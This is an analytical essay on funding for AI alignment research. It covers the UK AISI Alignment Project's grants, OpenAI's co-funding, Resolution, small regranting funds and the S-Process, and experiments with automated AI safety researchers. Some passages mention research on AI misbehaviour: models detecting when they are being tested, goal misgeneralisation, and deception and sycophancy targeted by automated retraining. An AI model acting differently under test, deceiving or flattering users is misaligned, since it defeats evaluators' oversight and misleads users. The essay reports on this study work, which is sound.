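AISI said that The Alignment Project, its research agenda for applicants, deliberately focused on areas that the AI safety community "currently underrates". AISI organised the questions by discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, and suggested that readers skip to their own. A cryptographer could therefore go straight to the questions meant for her field, whereas Open Philanthropy had grouped its 21 areas mostly by problem, so she had to work out which, if any, suited her skills.

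It also looked for applicants in unusual places. Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, posted a notice, *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference* (2025), on a forum for users of Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. He wrote that a core theme of the fund was to get more experts in complexity theory, learning dynamics and software verification working on safety, including people who had never done so.

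*Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, a short forum post, called the agenda "surprisingly theoretical / broad". Its range of disciplines was wider than its range of problems. AISI acknowledged that many of the alignment questions were about scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. In debate, one such method, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a weaker judge decides who is right. Complexity theorists can ask which claims a judge with limited computing power could check this way, and cognitive scientists can ask which arguments mislead people. AISI said the extra detail on scalable oversight reflected its team's past work, not a view about which topics mattered most.

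If debate turned out not to work, all of these researchers would have to find another problem at the same time, so their projects are a weaker hedge than the list of disciplines suggests. But the complexity theorists would keep their expertise, which would leave the field with a wider range of skills for whatever it tried next.

### From 800 applications to 60 grants

The UK government's grant notice, *The Alignment Project*, gave applicants six weeks to submit an expression of interest. Universities, nonprofits and companies could apply, usually for between £50,000 and £1 million. AISI planned to choose a shortlist within a week of the deadline, and each shortlisted applicant would then spend four weeks improving the proposal with a "research sponsor" from AISI.

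UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, which is at most 7.5% of all applications and 59% of the shortlist. The winners were in only eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

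This process suited newcomers in some ways. An economist could describe an idea briefly, and if AISI liked it, someone who knew AI safety would help her explain how it might reduce the risk, which most outsiders would find harder than the work in their own field. However, AISI chose which ideas to support before offering this help, and its criteria included feasibility and "actionability". A speculative proposal from a stranger could do badly on both.

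By February 2026, new backers had raised the total to £27 million, an average of £450,000 per project. That is about $36 million, close to the $40 million that Open Philanthropy planned to spend through its 2025 call. It is less than 4% of what Coefficient expects to spend on AI safety in 2026, but this comparison understates the government's contribution because AI safety is a broad category. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy spent only about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, compared with AISI's original £15 million (roughly $20 million).

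### Three of the projects

AISI highlighted three projects to show the range of its funding. One is from LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Bengio, which is developing Scientist AI, a system meant to be safe by design. Part of the system tracks the source and reliability of information on the web, so that the model can separate facts from opinions and is less likely to pick up bad behaviour from human writing. Another part combines a component that proposes hypotheses with a second that checks them. The two components communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk that it develops hidden aims.

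This is an unusual plan for building AI, but the people carrying it out mostly need machine-learning skills. Bengio also advises the fund, and AISI didn't explain in its announcement how it had handled this possible conflict of interest.

The second project brings in a skill that few AI safety researchers have. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are economists who work on mechanism design and information design, the study of how to choose rules, and decide who knows what, so that people pursuing their own aims still produce a good result. The team is modelling how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time, and what trade-offs follow. It is also studying "memory design". Developers can make an AI system forget a conversation, which may offer ways of shaping its behaviour that economists have never had with people.

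Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a neural network during training. Many networks can fit the same training data, and developers can't easily predict which one an optimiser will find. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an optimiser called Energy Conserving Descent, whose results should follow a known probability distribution. The Stanford team will test it at a larger scale and try to steer training towards complex, aligned solutions instead of simpler, misaligned ones. They will also test whether a change to the network's design makes training faster and improves performance, so success could make AI more capable as well as more predictable.

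### How many grantees came from outside machine learning?

AISI describes the 60 projects as spanning mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields, but its announcement doesn't include a count for each. Readers can roughly estimate the split from LawZero and 12 named researchers. Four of the 12 are the economists and Stanford researchers who lead the second and third projects above.

 

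The other eight names come from announcements by their institutions. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* names Ben Van Roy, Ramesh Johari and John Duchi. Amii (2026), a machine-learning institute in Alberta, names Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang. The ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen names three researchers who study whether models can detect when they are being tested. The last column of the table is a judgement about each person's earlier work.

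| Home discipline | Grantees | How close is their earlier research to machine learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | Bergemann, Morris | Distant |
| Physics | Silverstein, Ganguli | Silverstein distant, Ganguli close |
| Management science | Johari, Van Roy | Johari distant, Van Roy close |
| Statistics | Duchi, Kong, Jiang | Close |
| Machine learning | LawZero, Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko, Jonas Geiping | The same field |

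Nine of these 13 grantees have a home discipline other than machine learning, but only four had done most of their earlier research far from machine learning. If the rest were similar, that would mean about 42 of the 60 projects by the first measure and about 18 by the second. The lower figure is a better guide to skills, since the higher one includes people such as Van Roy, who is best known for his work on reinforcement learning. Even with a random sample of 13, the lower figure could be anywhere from roughly eight to 35, and this sample isn't random, because AISI picked some of the examples to show variety.

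Still, at least six of the 13 work in economics, physics or statistics, whereas only one of the 41 Open Phil fellows' profiles named a department outside computing and engineering. This is partly because the fellowship was for students of AI. The Alignment Project also mostly drew on skills that universities had already paid for.

### OpenAI's case for the hedge

OpenAI gave £5.6 million ($7.5 million), about a fifth of the total and enough for 12 projects of average size. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, it argued for supporting research that would matter "even if today's dominant methods turn out not to scale" as the company expects. It wrote that progress towards highly capable AI might depend on breakthroughs that change the alignment problem itself, in which case the field would especially need people outside the companies doing foundational, "uncorrelated" work.

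This is the same argument as in the example of two methods, and it is notable because OpenAI relies on the dominant methods. But OpenAI didn't say how likely those methods are to fail, so its statement gives little guidance on how much to spend on alternatives.

OpenAI also stands to benefit from the argument. In the same announcement it defended iterative deployment, its policy of releasing more capable models step by step and strengthening safeguards as it does so. A modest grant to outside theorists makes that policy look more prudent without slowing releases. The company proposed that its own staff do research that needs advanced models and a lot of computing, while independent researchers explore other ideas. If OpenAI hires only for its own share of the research, most of the jobs students see will still be in experimental work.

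It is also debatable whether a company should help pay for grants from an institute that tests its models. OpenAI said its money would not influence which proposals AISI chose and would only let AISI fund more of those it had already vetted. That arrangement is better for variety than a separate OpenAI programme would have been, because AISI had chosen the research areas before OpenAI joined.

### The second round

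When AISI announced the grants in February 2026, it said that applications for the next round would open that summer. The government's press release said the same, and in March UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* still said that the fund expected to reopen in summer. But by August the fund's home page, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, said that the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it did expect to run other academic grant programmes. AISI gave no reason, and it doesn't seem to have announced a replacement since.

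The fund may have run out of money. According to AISI's August page, first-round awards totalled over £27 million, which was the size of the whole fund in February. A second round would have needed new contributions from the government or its partners.

AISI also lost some of the people who ran the project. Irving left to found Resolution with Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts, two colleagues from AISI's alignment team, and with researchers from Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to alignment. Holness-Tofts had led strategy and operations for the Alignment Project, according to the MATS page *Alex Holness-Tofts*. Their departure would have made another round harder to run, but neither AISI nor Resolution has said that it caused the change of plan.

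The cancellation probably mattered most to the 41 shortlisted applicants who didn't get a grant. They had already worked with AISI to improve their proposals, and a second round was the obvious place to resubmit them. At the average grant size, funding all 41 would cost about £18 million. AISI presumably had good reasons to reject some of them, but another funder could review the rest with much less effort than it would take to start a new call.

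Resolution may make up part of the loss. It will receive $108 million, plus another $52 million if it hires well enough and needs the computing, according to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The full $160 million is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project. Coefficient Giving decided in six weeks, while AISI's applicants waited about five months between the deadline and the public announcement. Resolution plans to work on complexity theory, learning theory and game theory, among other subjects, so total spending on theory could rise even without another public round.

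But the two ways of spending money serve different people. In its launch post, Resolution argued that researchers with different theories should work in the same building, because separate organisations that share ideas only every six months will have time for only a handful of exchanges if superintelligence is a few years away. This is a good reason to bring theorists together, but a professor at Yale who wants to spend a third of her time on AI safety can't easily join. Resolution also doesn't plan to recruit people who still need substantial mentoring, and acknowledged that it might reduce their opportunities by hiring the experienced researchers who could have taught them.

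The 60 projects also had many institutions and more than a dozen backers, while Resolution starts with a single funder, Coefficient. Resolution criticised AI companies for letting their safety work narrow to "too few total bets", and it plans to protect variety by giving a handful of research directors control over their own hiring and research. Those directors will still report to one chief, and if Coefficient changes its mind, all of them could be affected at once.

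### Smaller public programmes

AISI's first grant scheme was for "systemic" safety, which concerns what happens when hospitals, banks and power grids come to rely on AI. UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* announced 20 seed grants of up to £200,000 each. Granted AI, a commercial grants directory, lists £8.5 million for the whole scheme and £4 million for this first phase, which matches 20 grants at the maximum. It isn't clear whether AISI awarded the other £4.5 million. These projects can draw on people who understand a particular industry, expertise that the Alignment Project's agenda mostly leaves out.

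The Challenge Fund opened in March 2025 to universities and nonprofits in any country. UK AISI's *Grants* describes awards of £50,000 to £200,000 for work on four security challenges, including how to stop people from manipulating AI systems or getting around their safeguards. The fund suits security researchers better than theorists. Applicants had to propose work that would not happen without the grant, which is a sensible rule for a funder that wants to add skills rather than pay for research already under way.

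AISI normally pays Challenge Fund grantees monthly in arrears, after they report on agreed milestones. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025) sets out the same terms for the larger fund. This protects taxpayers, but a small nonprofit may not have the cash to pay salaries before being reimbursed. Milestones also suit experiments better than proofs, because mathematicians can rarely predict when they will prove a lemma. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute gave its scientists much more freedom.

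Canada has made small awards through CIFAR, which had supported neural networks when they were unfashionable and now runs the research programme of the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Davidson (2025), in *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*, reported that CIFAR would give up to $1 million to Canadian projects in the Alignment Project. Four researchers won grants, which would average at most $250,000 each. In March 2026, after AISI's round had ended, CIFAR awarded over $1 million more for research on "sociotechnical" problems, which arise from how people and institutions use AI.

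The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government agency for ambitious research, also funds rare skills through its Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams with expertise in category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, and in formal verification, which uses proofs to check that software meets its specification.

### Can a public hedge last?

Governments can give the field a source of judgement that doesn't depend on Moskovitz or on donors from AI companies, but they also have to explain their spending to voters. In the February press release, ministers justified alignment research as a way to build public trust in AI, speed up its adoption, shorten waits for medical scans and create jobs. Those reasons fit research that makes current systems more reliable better than they fit a hedge, because research meant for a world in which current methods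 fail may have no results to show while those methods still seem to work.

Announcing grants at summits may also favour new programmes over old ones. AISI first announced its systemic safety grants at an international AI summit in Seoul, and British ministers announced the Alignment Project's grants at another in India. A minister can make news there by launching a fund or bringing in a partner like OpenAI, but probably not by renewing a theorist's salary for a third year.

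Political priorities can shift too. In February 2025, the government changed AISI's name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. The Challenge Fund, with its four security challenges, opened the next month. But AISI still supported unfashionable work after the change, launching the much more theoretical Alignment Project.

Newcomers to AI safety spend a larger share of a short grant learning the field than they would of a long one. If an economist needs six months to learn enough to be useful, that takes up a quarter of a two-year grant but only a twelfth of a six-year one. Economists who doubt they will get a second grant also have less reason to spend those six months learning.

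An interruption in funding does more harm when the grantee has fewer options afterwards, so one-off rounds are riskiest for the people with the rarest skills. Bergemann and Morris will keep their professorships when the money runs out, and could go on thinking about AI with little support. The ELLIS Institute's grant pays five people to work full time for two years. They may need new jobs afterwards, but plenty of employers want people who can test language models. A young complexity theorist who has spent two years on debate has far fewer job options, and may leave the field.

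AISI could reduce that risk by holding back some money. With the same £27 million, it could have funded 40 projects at the average price and saved £9 million to renew the best 20. This would have meant rejecting 20 more applicants at the start, and government budget rules might make it hard to save money for later years. But Britain's research councils already fund centres that take in doctoral students over several years, so longer commitments are possible. If transformative AI arrived within two years, however, the £9 million would be spent too late, and funding all 60 projects at once would have been better.

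## Who pays for research that the largest funders pass over?

A heterodox agenda is a research programme based on assumptions that most funders and AI companies don't share. In AI safety, people with such agendas include mathematicians trying to define what an agent is, and biologists and physicists who think their field can explain how AI systems will behave. Others work on systems unlike today's language models, as LawZero does with Scientist AI.

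Researchers whom the largest funders pass over often have no early results to show. Nora Ammann co-founded PIBBSS, an organisation that brings scientists from other fields into AI safety. In a reply to *Why I funded PIBBSS*, she wrote that she had seen many intriguing theories lead nowhere because they had no experiments to guide them. Without early results, a grantmaker has to judge the argument itself, and few know enough mathematics or biology to do that. Many of these researchers also work alone and need only a year's salary, which is less than large funders usually like to give.

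### Three early bets

The Long-Term Future Fund specialised in small, speculative grants. It belonged to EA Funds, which was part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes using evidence to do the most good. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) describes 27 grants totalling $1.65 million, including $35,000 for John Wentworth, an independent researcher.

Wentworth wanted to test the natural abstraction hypothesis. The hypothesis is that most details of a physical system stop mattering at a distance, so a short summary captures the details that still matter, and that many kinds of mind will learn to think in terms of the same summaries. If so, an advanced AI might have concepts that match human ones, and researchers could look for them. Four of the fund's six managers gave the proposal the highest possible score, one scored it lower, and one didn't score it.

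That funding kept Wentworth working on theory, and other funders later gave him much more. In 2025 Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $258,000 for Wentworth's research and $230,000 for his collaborator David Lorell's. The two have published theorems about when one agent's concepts can be translated into another's. But the original claim about the world remains unsettled, and the continued funding shows only that some evaluators still find the work promising.

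The same round included up to $200,000 for David Krueger, who was starting a laboratory at the University of Cambridge. Krueger used ordinary deep learning methods, so the grant was a bet on a new place to do safety research more than on an unorthodox agenda. Adam Gleave, who assessed the grant, thought only one university group had enough people working on technical AI safety. He estimated that graduates of a specialised laboratory would save six months to a year of reading and clarifying their ideas. He also hoped Krueger would recruit students with no connection to effective altruism, a movement that had influenced much of the field.

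Krueger could spend the money as he liked, including on a student the fund would have rejected. Gleave accepted this because Krueger had good reason to choose well and needed to make offers quickly. The fund also arranged for the Survival and Flourishing Fund to cover up to $120,000 of the cost if the latter also decided to support him.

In 2022 Krueger and several co-authors published an early demonstration of goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI system keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. It isn't clear how much the grant contributed to that work. Cambridge had Krueger's laboratory for only a few years before he moved to the University of Montreal, though the students he trained kept their skills.

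Since 2022, PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) has run a fellowship of about three months that pairs researchers from fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology and political theory with AI safety mentors. In 2024, Ryan Kidd of MATS gave PIBBSS $25,000. He explained that the main funders of technical safety research had "pivoted more towards applied research", or towards basic research useful for governance, such as evaluations.

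Kidd thought MATS had a better mix of research overall than PIBBSS. But MATS and the AI companies already covered mainstream work, so he expected PIBBSS to add something they lacked. His donation was a hedge, because he thought some of PIBBSS's research had a low chance of success but could be critical if the usual plans for alignment failed, or if there was more time than he expected. He admitted that he didn't know how to evaluate such speculative research himself and was relying on PIBBSS to do it.

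He also thought his donation probably made little difference to what PIBBSS did, because it already had a large budget, and he worried that it was drifting towards mainstream interpretability. Ammann replied that she hadn't been entirely happy with the organisation's research output in its first two years. She wanted theorists to have more contact with experiments, and thought about 10–15% of fellows should do empirical machine learning. If the share rose above 20%, she would worry about losing what made the programme distinctive.

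Kidd's favourite results included those of Adam Shai, a neuroscientist. Shai and his colleagues used computational mechanics, a theory from physics about what a system must remember of the past to predict the future. The theory predicted a particular geometric pattern inside a small neural network, and they found it. Shai then co-founded the research organisation Simplex to continue the work. Ammann pointed out that Shai's ideas were already fairly mature when PIBBSS began to support them. Another former fellow, the law professor Gabriel Weil, works on using liability law to make AI companies pay for the harm they cause.

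PIBBSS has since grown and renamed itself Principles of Intelligence, though the fellowship keeps the old name. PIBBSS (2026) reports more than 73 alumni and plans for a first winter cohort of about 20 researchers in Cape Town. The organisation also offers two-year postdoctoral jobs with the Fields Institute, a mathematics centre in Toronto. The jobs are in interpretability, which Kidd feared would take over, but they use geometry and methods from theoretical physics. So PIBBSS may be moving toward more conventional problems while still adding rare skills to the field.

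### Giving each judge a budget

Kidd made his grant through Manifund, which raises money and gives AI safety experts separate budgets to donate, a practice called regranting. Manifund (2025) set each budget at $100,000 or more. The expert finds a project and decides alone whether to support it. Manifund then reviews the recommendation and pays the grantee, sometimes in less than a week.

Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 331 grants to 201 projects, worth $5.1 million in total. The average grant was about $15,000, enough to help a researcher test an idea but not to support a long research programme.

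Manifund's best-known success is Timaeus, a group that works on singular learning theory, an unusual branch of mathematics. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026), four regrantors, including Kidd, gave it $143,000 in August 2023 to get started. Within three years, it had merged with Resolution, the field's largest new organisation.

Manifund argues that a few successes like this can prove the programme's value. They could if regranting caused them, but Richardson (2025), in *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, wrote that Manifund's regrantors were Timaeus's first funders but not its largest, and may have sped it up by months. Resolution's $160 million from Coefficient also pays for a much larger group of researchers, so most of it can't count as a return on the original $143,000.

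The Survival and Flourishing Fund also lets individual judges act on their own enthusiasm, but it combines their decisions. It calls its method the S-Process. The 2025 round had 12 judges, called recommenders, and worked as follows:

1. Each recommender estimates how useful another dollar would be to each applicant, depending on how much the applicant already has. The first $50,000 might be very useful to a theorist who has no salary, and the next $50,000 much less so.
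2. The recommenders discuss the applications and revise their estimates.
3. Tallinn makes similar estimates for the recommenders, which determine how much of his money each of them allocates.
4. An algorithm takes turns among the recommenders, giving each one's next dollars to the applicant that recommender thinks can use them best.
5. Tallinn makes any final changes to the amounts.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains that the S-Process favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone finds acceptable.

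### One judge in favour, three against

Suppose, for example, that four judges have $400,000 between them, and five projects each need $100,000. The judges agree about four of the projects but not about the fifth, a new mathematical theory.

| Project | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Judge 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
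| D | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| New theory | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.25 |

If the judges pool their money and rank the projects by average score, they fund A, B, C and D, and the theorist gets nothing. If each judge has $100,000 to spend separately, the first judge funds the theorist and the other three share the cost of A, B and C. D, which all four judges found only tolerable, goes unfunded.

Separate budgets also ignore how much the other judges dislike a project. If they thought the theory was harmful and each scored it −5, its average would fall to −1.25, but the first judge could still fund it. That is dangerous for research that could cause real harm, but much less of a problem for a theory whose most likely failure is a wasted salary.

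The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 results include a real comparison of this kind. The fund created a simulated recommender that used the average of everyone's estimates. Of the human recommenders, six were in the main track and three each were in the Freedom and Fairness tracks. The table shows what they recommended for four recipients, in thousands of dollars.

| Recipient | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Simulated average | Total |
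|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIBBSS | 12 | 1,002 | 0 | 0 | 1,014 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 46 | 1,561 | 0 | 0 | 1,607 |
| John Wentworth | 108 | 120 | 0 | 30 | 258 |
| FAR.AI | 63 | 10 | 170 | 676 | 919 |

PIBBSS got nearly all of its recommendation from the Freedom track and nothing from the simulated average. For FAR.AI, which does mostly experimental work, almost three-quarters of the total came from the average. The comparison is imperfect because recommenders value an applicant's next dollar less once the applicant has plenty of money. PIBBSS might have received something from the average if it had received less from the Freedom track.

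PIBBSS also couldn't count on the whole sum. Under the recommendation, Tallinn would match dollar for dollar up to $994,000 that PIBBSS raised from other donors by the end of June 2026. Only about $20,000 came without that condition. Matching encourages grantees to find several sources of income, but it also means that an unpopular project must persuade other donors before it can receive the money that one enthusiast wanted to give it.

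Lightcone Commons, a platform that Oliver Habryka launched in 2026, extends the S-Process to many donors. Each donor ranks the evaluators or the projects, each evaluator ranks projects, and nobody can veto a grant. Donors who want to support the same project share the cost in proportion to their budgets. For example, if two donors have equal budgets, one might want a project to receive up to $100,000 and the other up to $150,000. Each would then pay $50,000 of the first $100,000, and the second donor would pay the remaining $50,000.

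Evaluators on Lightcone Commons can limit themselves to subjects they know, so a logician could choose to assess only proposals in logic. But evaluators earn 2% of the money that donors allocate through them, and donors will probably trust evaluators whose taste is close to their own, so an evaluator with unusual views could have little money to direct and earn little. Staff also rate each application from one to five stars before evaluators see it, and a low rating could discourage them from supporting an unusual proposal.

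### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund closed in 2026, after making more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million over nine years. In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, its head, Caleb Parikh, wrote that he and the other managers had other valuable work to do and that many more funders now made small AI safety grants. Some of the grants he was most excited about, such as those to individuals, had also created legal trouble for the Centre for Effective Altruism, and over time he had considered fewer of them.

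Parikh also thought full-time grantmakers rarely know any area well enough to back overlooked or "low status" ideas with conviction. The fund had tried to avoid this by relying on people who spent most of their time doing research or running organisations. It planned to spend about $2.8 million of its remaining money on existing applicants and similar projects, mainly through Lightcone Commons. About $0.9 million more would go to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

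EA Funds' new *Transformative AI Fund* typically gives grants of $10,000 to $150,000 and rarely more than $300,000. It describes its money as "early-stage, fast, and tolerant of failure". Anyone can apply at any time, and EA Funds expects many of the best grants to be for projects its staff would never have thought to request. It also expects most grants to achieve little or nothing, with an occasional great success making up for the rest.

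Such a fund should suit heterodox researchers, but there are two reasons for doubt. It has a full-time staff, and Parikh, who will advise them, thought that having such a staff made it hard to back unpopular ideas. The fund also sees a shortage of organisations as the field's main problem, so it may prefer a founder to a theorist who wants to work alone.

"Tolerant of failure" can also mean two things. A fund can accept that most of its grants will fail, or it can keep supporting a good researcher after a failure, as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute often did. EA Funds has clearly promised the first. But a theorist deciding whether to spend two years on a risky idea needs support that continues after a failure, which a single grant of $100,000 doesn't provide.

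Donors have little evidence yet about the new Transformative AI Fund. Giving What We Can, which advises donors, said in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) that it could not transfer its recommendation from the old fund to one with a new team. It plans to evaluate the new fund in early 2027. Longview Philanthropy is also closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, the only other fund that Giving What We Can had relied on for this cause.

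### Are unpopular agendas just weak?

The largest funders may pass over an agenda simply because it isn't very good. As Gleave described in 2021, strong doctoral applicants can usually find money elsewhere, so the people who apply to a small fund are disproportionately those whom others have rejected. The same is probably true of research agendas.

But it matters why the other funders said no. Gleave recommended $250,000 for Amon Elders, who wanted to do a doctorate in Britain, because Elders wasn't eligible for most of the usual funding. Elders went on to receive five offers, from universities including Oxford and Cambridge. His lack of money was no evidence that he was a weak candidate. Similarly, if a large funder turns down a theorist because the grant would be too small or legally awkward, that is little evidence against the theory. Coefficient's low opinion of most agent foundations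 work in 2024 is stronger evidence, since its staff had thought about the research itself.

Unorthodox research also has a mixed record. Ammann was disappointed with some of PIBBSS's early output, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave up its technical work. PIBBSS responded by asking for more contact with experiments. Adam Scholl, a commenter, questioned this. He doubted that Darwin, Carnot or Shannon had depended on quick feedback from the systems of their day, and asked whether PIBBSS would have admitted people like them. PIBBSS's research director, Lucas Teixeira, replied that it would, and that Carnot and Shannon had probably learned a lot from the practical engineering around them.

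A funder may do well to back unusual projects that only one judge loves, even if most unusual projects are weak. Suppose 20 out of 100 unusual projects are good, and each of four judges independently loves half of the good ones and a tenth of the bad ones. If the funder supports only projects that at least two judges love, it supports about 18, of which 14 are good. If one judge is enough, it supports about 46, of which 19 are good.

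The looser rule adds 28 projects, five of them good. If all the projects cost the same and the bad ones are worthless, the additions are worthwhile only if a good project is worth about six times its cost. That seems plausible for a $35,000 grant that might start a new line of research, but less so for a $10 million institute. It therefore makes sense to use the one-admirer rule for small grants and ask for wider agreement before making large ones.

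### Do small funders think for themselves?

That calculation assumes the judges are independent. If all four had the same opinions, they would all love the same projects, and the funder would find only 10 of the 20 good ones, however many judges it employed. So the number of small funders matters less than whether they disagree.

Many of the same people advise several of these funders. Habryka helped manage the Long-Term Future Fund and now runs Lightcone Commons and evaluates for it. Parikh led the Long-Term Future Fund, directs the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and evaluates projects for Lightcone Commons. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made recommendations for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025 and signed up to evaluate for Lightcone Commons the next year. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz did the same, and says in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that he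 has taken part in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process four times.

Manifund's judges come from a somewhat different group. The first ten regrantors Manifund announced for 2025 included people from Google DeepMind, the evaluation groups METR and Apollo, and Longview. They know the field well, but most came from the kinds of organisation that already set its priorities. None seems to have been chosen for expertise in biology or pure mathematics.

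The 2025 recommenders discussed the same applications but still reached very different views of PIBBSS. The Freedom track's three recommenders allocated $14 million, or 41% of the round, although the fund had expected $2–4 million. Tallinn seems quite willing to give a lot of money on the advice of a minority of recommenders.

Small funders can also be narrow. In *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence*, a grantmaker with a budget on Lightcone Commons counts it against academics if they haven't considered, or don't accept, the arguments that a misaligned superintelligence is a serious risk. This criterion differs from the mainstream preference for quick experiments, so it could help some theorists whom Coefficient would reject, but it would also exclude a sceptical economist whose methods the field lacks.

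The sources of money overlap even more than the judges. By a rough count, mathematical theories of agency received about $1.7 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, all of it from Tallinn. Of the roughly $24 million listed for Lightcone Commons's first round, Tallinn offered $10 million on the condition that others matched it, and Moskovitz offered about $5 million. Judges with different opinions can protect a theorist from one evaluator's prejudice, but both programmes could lose much of their money in the same year if Tallinn's priorities changed.

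## Will AI that does research make varied human training less valuable?

PhD fellowships and long grants are worth funding only if people can still do useful research when they finish training, and that may not be true for much longer. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in May that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw a more than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. A student who begins a five-year doctorate this autumn will finish in 2031. If AI systems do most safety research by then, the funder will have paid for training in obsolete skills. It might have done better to buy computing power, or to save the money and hire AI workers later, as the research organisation Forethought has suggested.

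If a graduate's work were worthless whenever Clark's prediction came true, a doctorate would have to be 2.5 times as valuable in the other cases to justify the same price. That assumption is probably too pessimistic, because Clark's forecast is about building models, and a company could automate that work before anyone knew how to make the models safe.

The usual reply to this objection is that when AI makes research faster to carry out, choosing problems and judging results become the scarce skills. Suppose a project takes ten hours: eight for coding and experiments, and two for choosing the question and judging the results. Someone who chooses and judges twice as fast finishes in nine hours and can complete 11% more projects in the same time. If AI cuts the eight hours to 48 minutes, that person finishes in 1.8 hours instead of 2.8 and can complete 56% more.

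This reply fails if AI systems also become good at choosing and judging, and it supports varied training only if people from different disciplines would notice different things.

### When the agents had a score to improve

The best evidence for the objection comes from an experiment at Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked research agents built on Claude, the company's AI model, to fix ten known failures of language models, including deception, revealing private information, and sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. For each failure, five agents read the literature, proposed ways to retrain a small model, tested them and shared the results for up to 48 hours. A method's score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed, averaged over three to five public benchmarks. The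 averaging gave a zero to any method that did not improve every benchmark.

For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then tried a leading method for each failure on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the improvements persisted.

They also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas. The researchers had an average of 2.5 years' experience, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop a method, and their ideas covered seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

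Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers submitted an idea once and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents revised theirs for up to two days. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so luck inflates it. Averages can also mislead. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and six researchers' proposals closed 20%, but the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

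Even so, an agent was much cheaper than a researcher, at about $4 an hour compared with $150. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, not counting the computing for their experiments, while one researcher's eight hours cost $1,200.

The experiment also tested part of the reply. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two sets did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either. But people had already chosen the failures and the benchmarks, and had written the papers that every agent read. In a single trial on sycophancy, removing the literature review cut the share of the gap closed from 29.4% to 20.7%.

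Wen, Qiu and colleagues' earlier project, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, followed a similar pattern. The problem was how to train a strong model using only supervision from a weaker one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that two people recovered about 23% of the possible improvement in a week, while agents recovered 97% in 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and people had again chosen the problem and how to score it.

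Chen and colleagues seem to have become more cautious about how far their result extends. Their blog post was called *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the paper's title drops "reliably" and restricts the claim to "well-characterized" failures. The agents had something to improve only because someone had noticed a failure and built a test for it.

### When they had an open question

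In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions with no score attached, taken from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model that works with tables is given data unlike its training data. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, and separate credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

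They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Yet the agents had done all the engineering, repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments with little human help beyond a software fix, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. Nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

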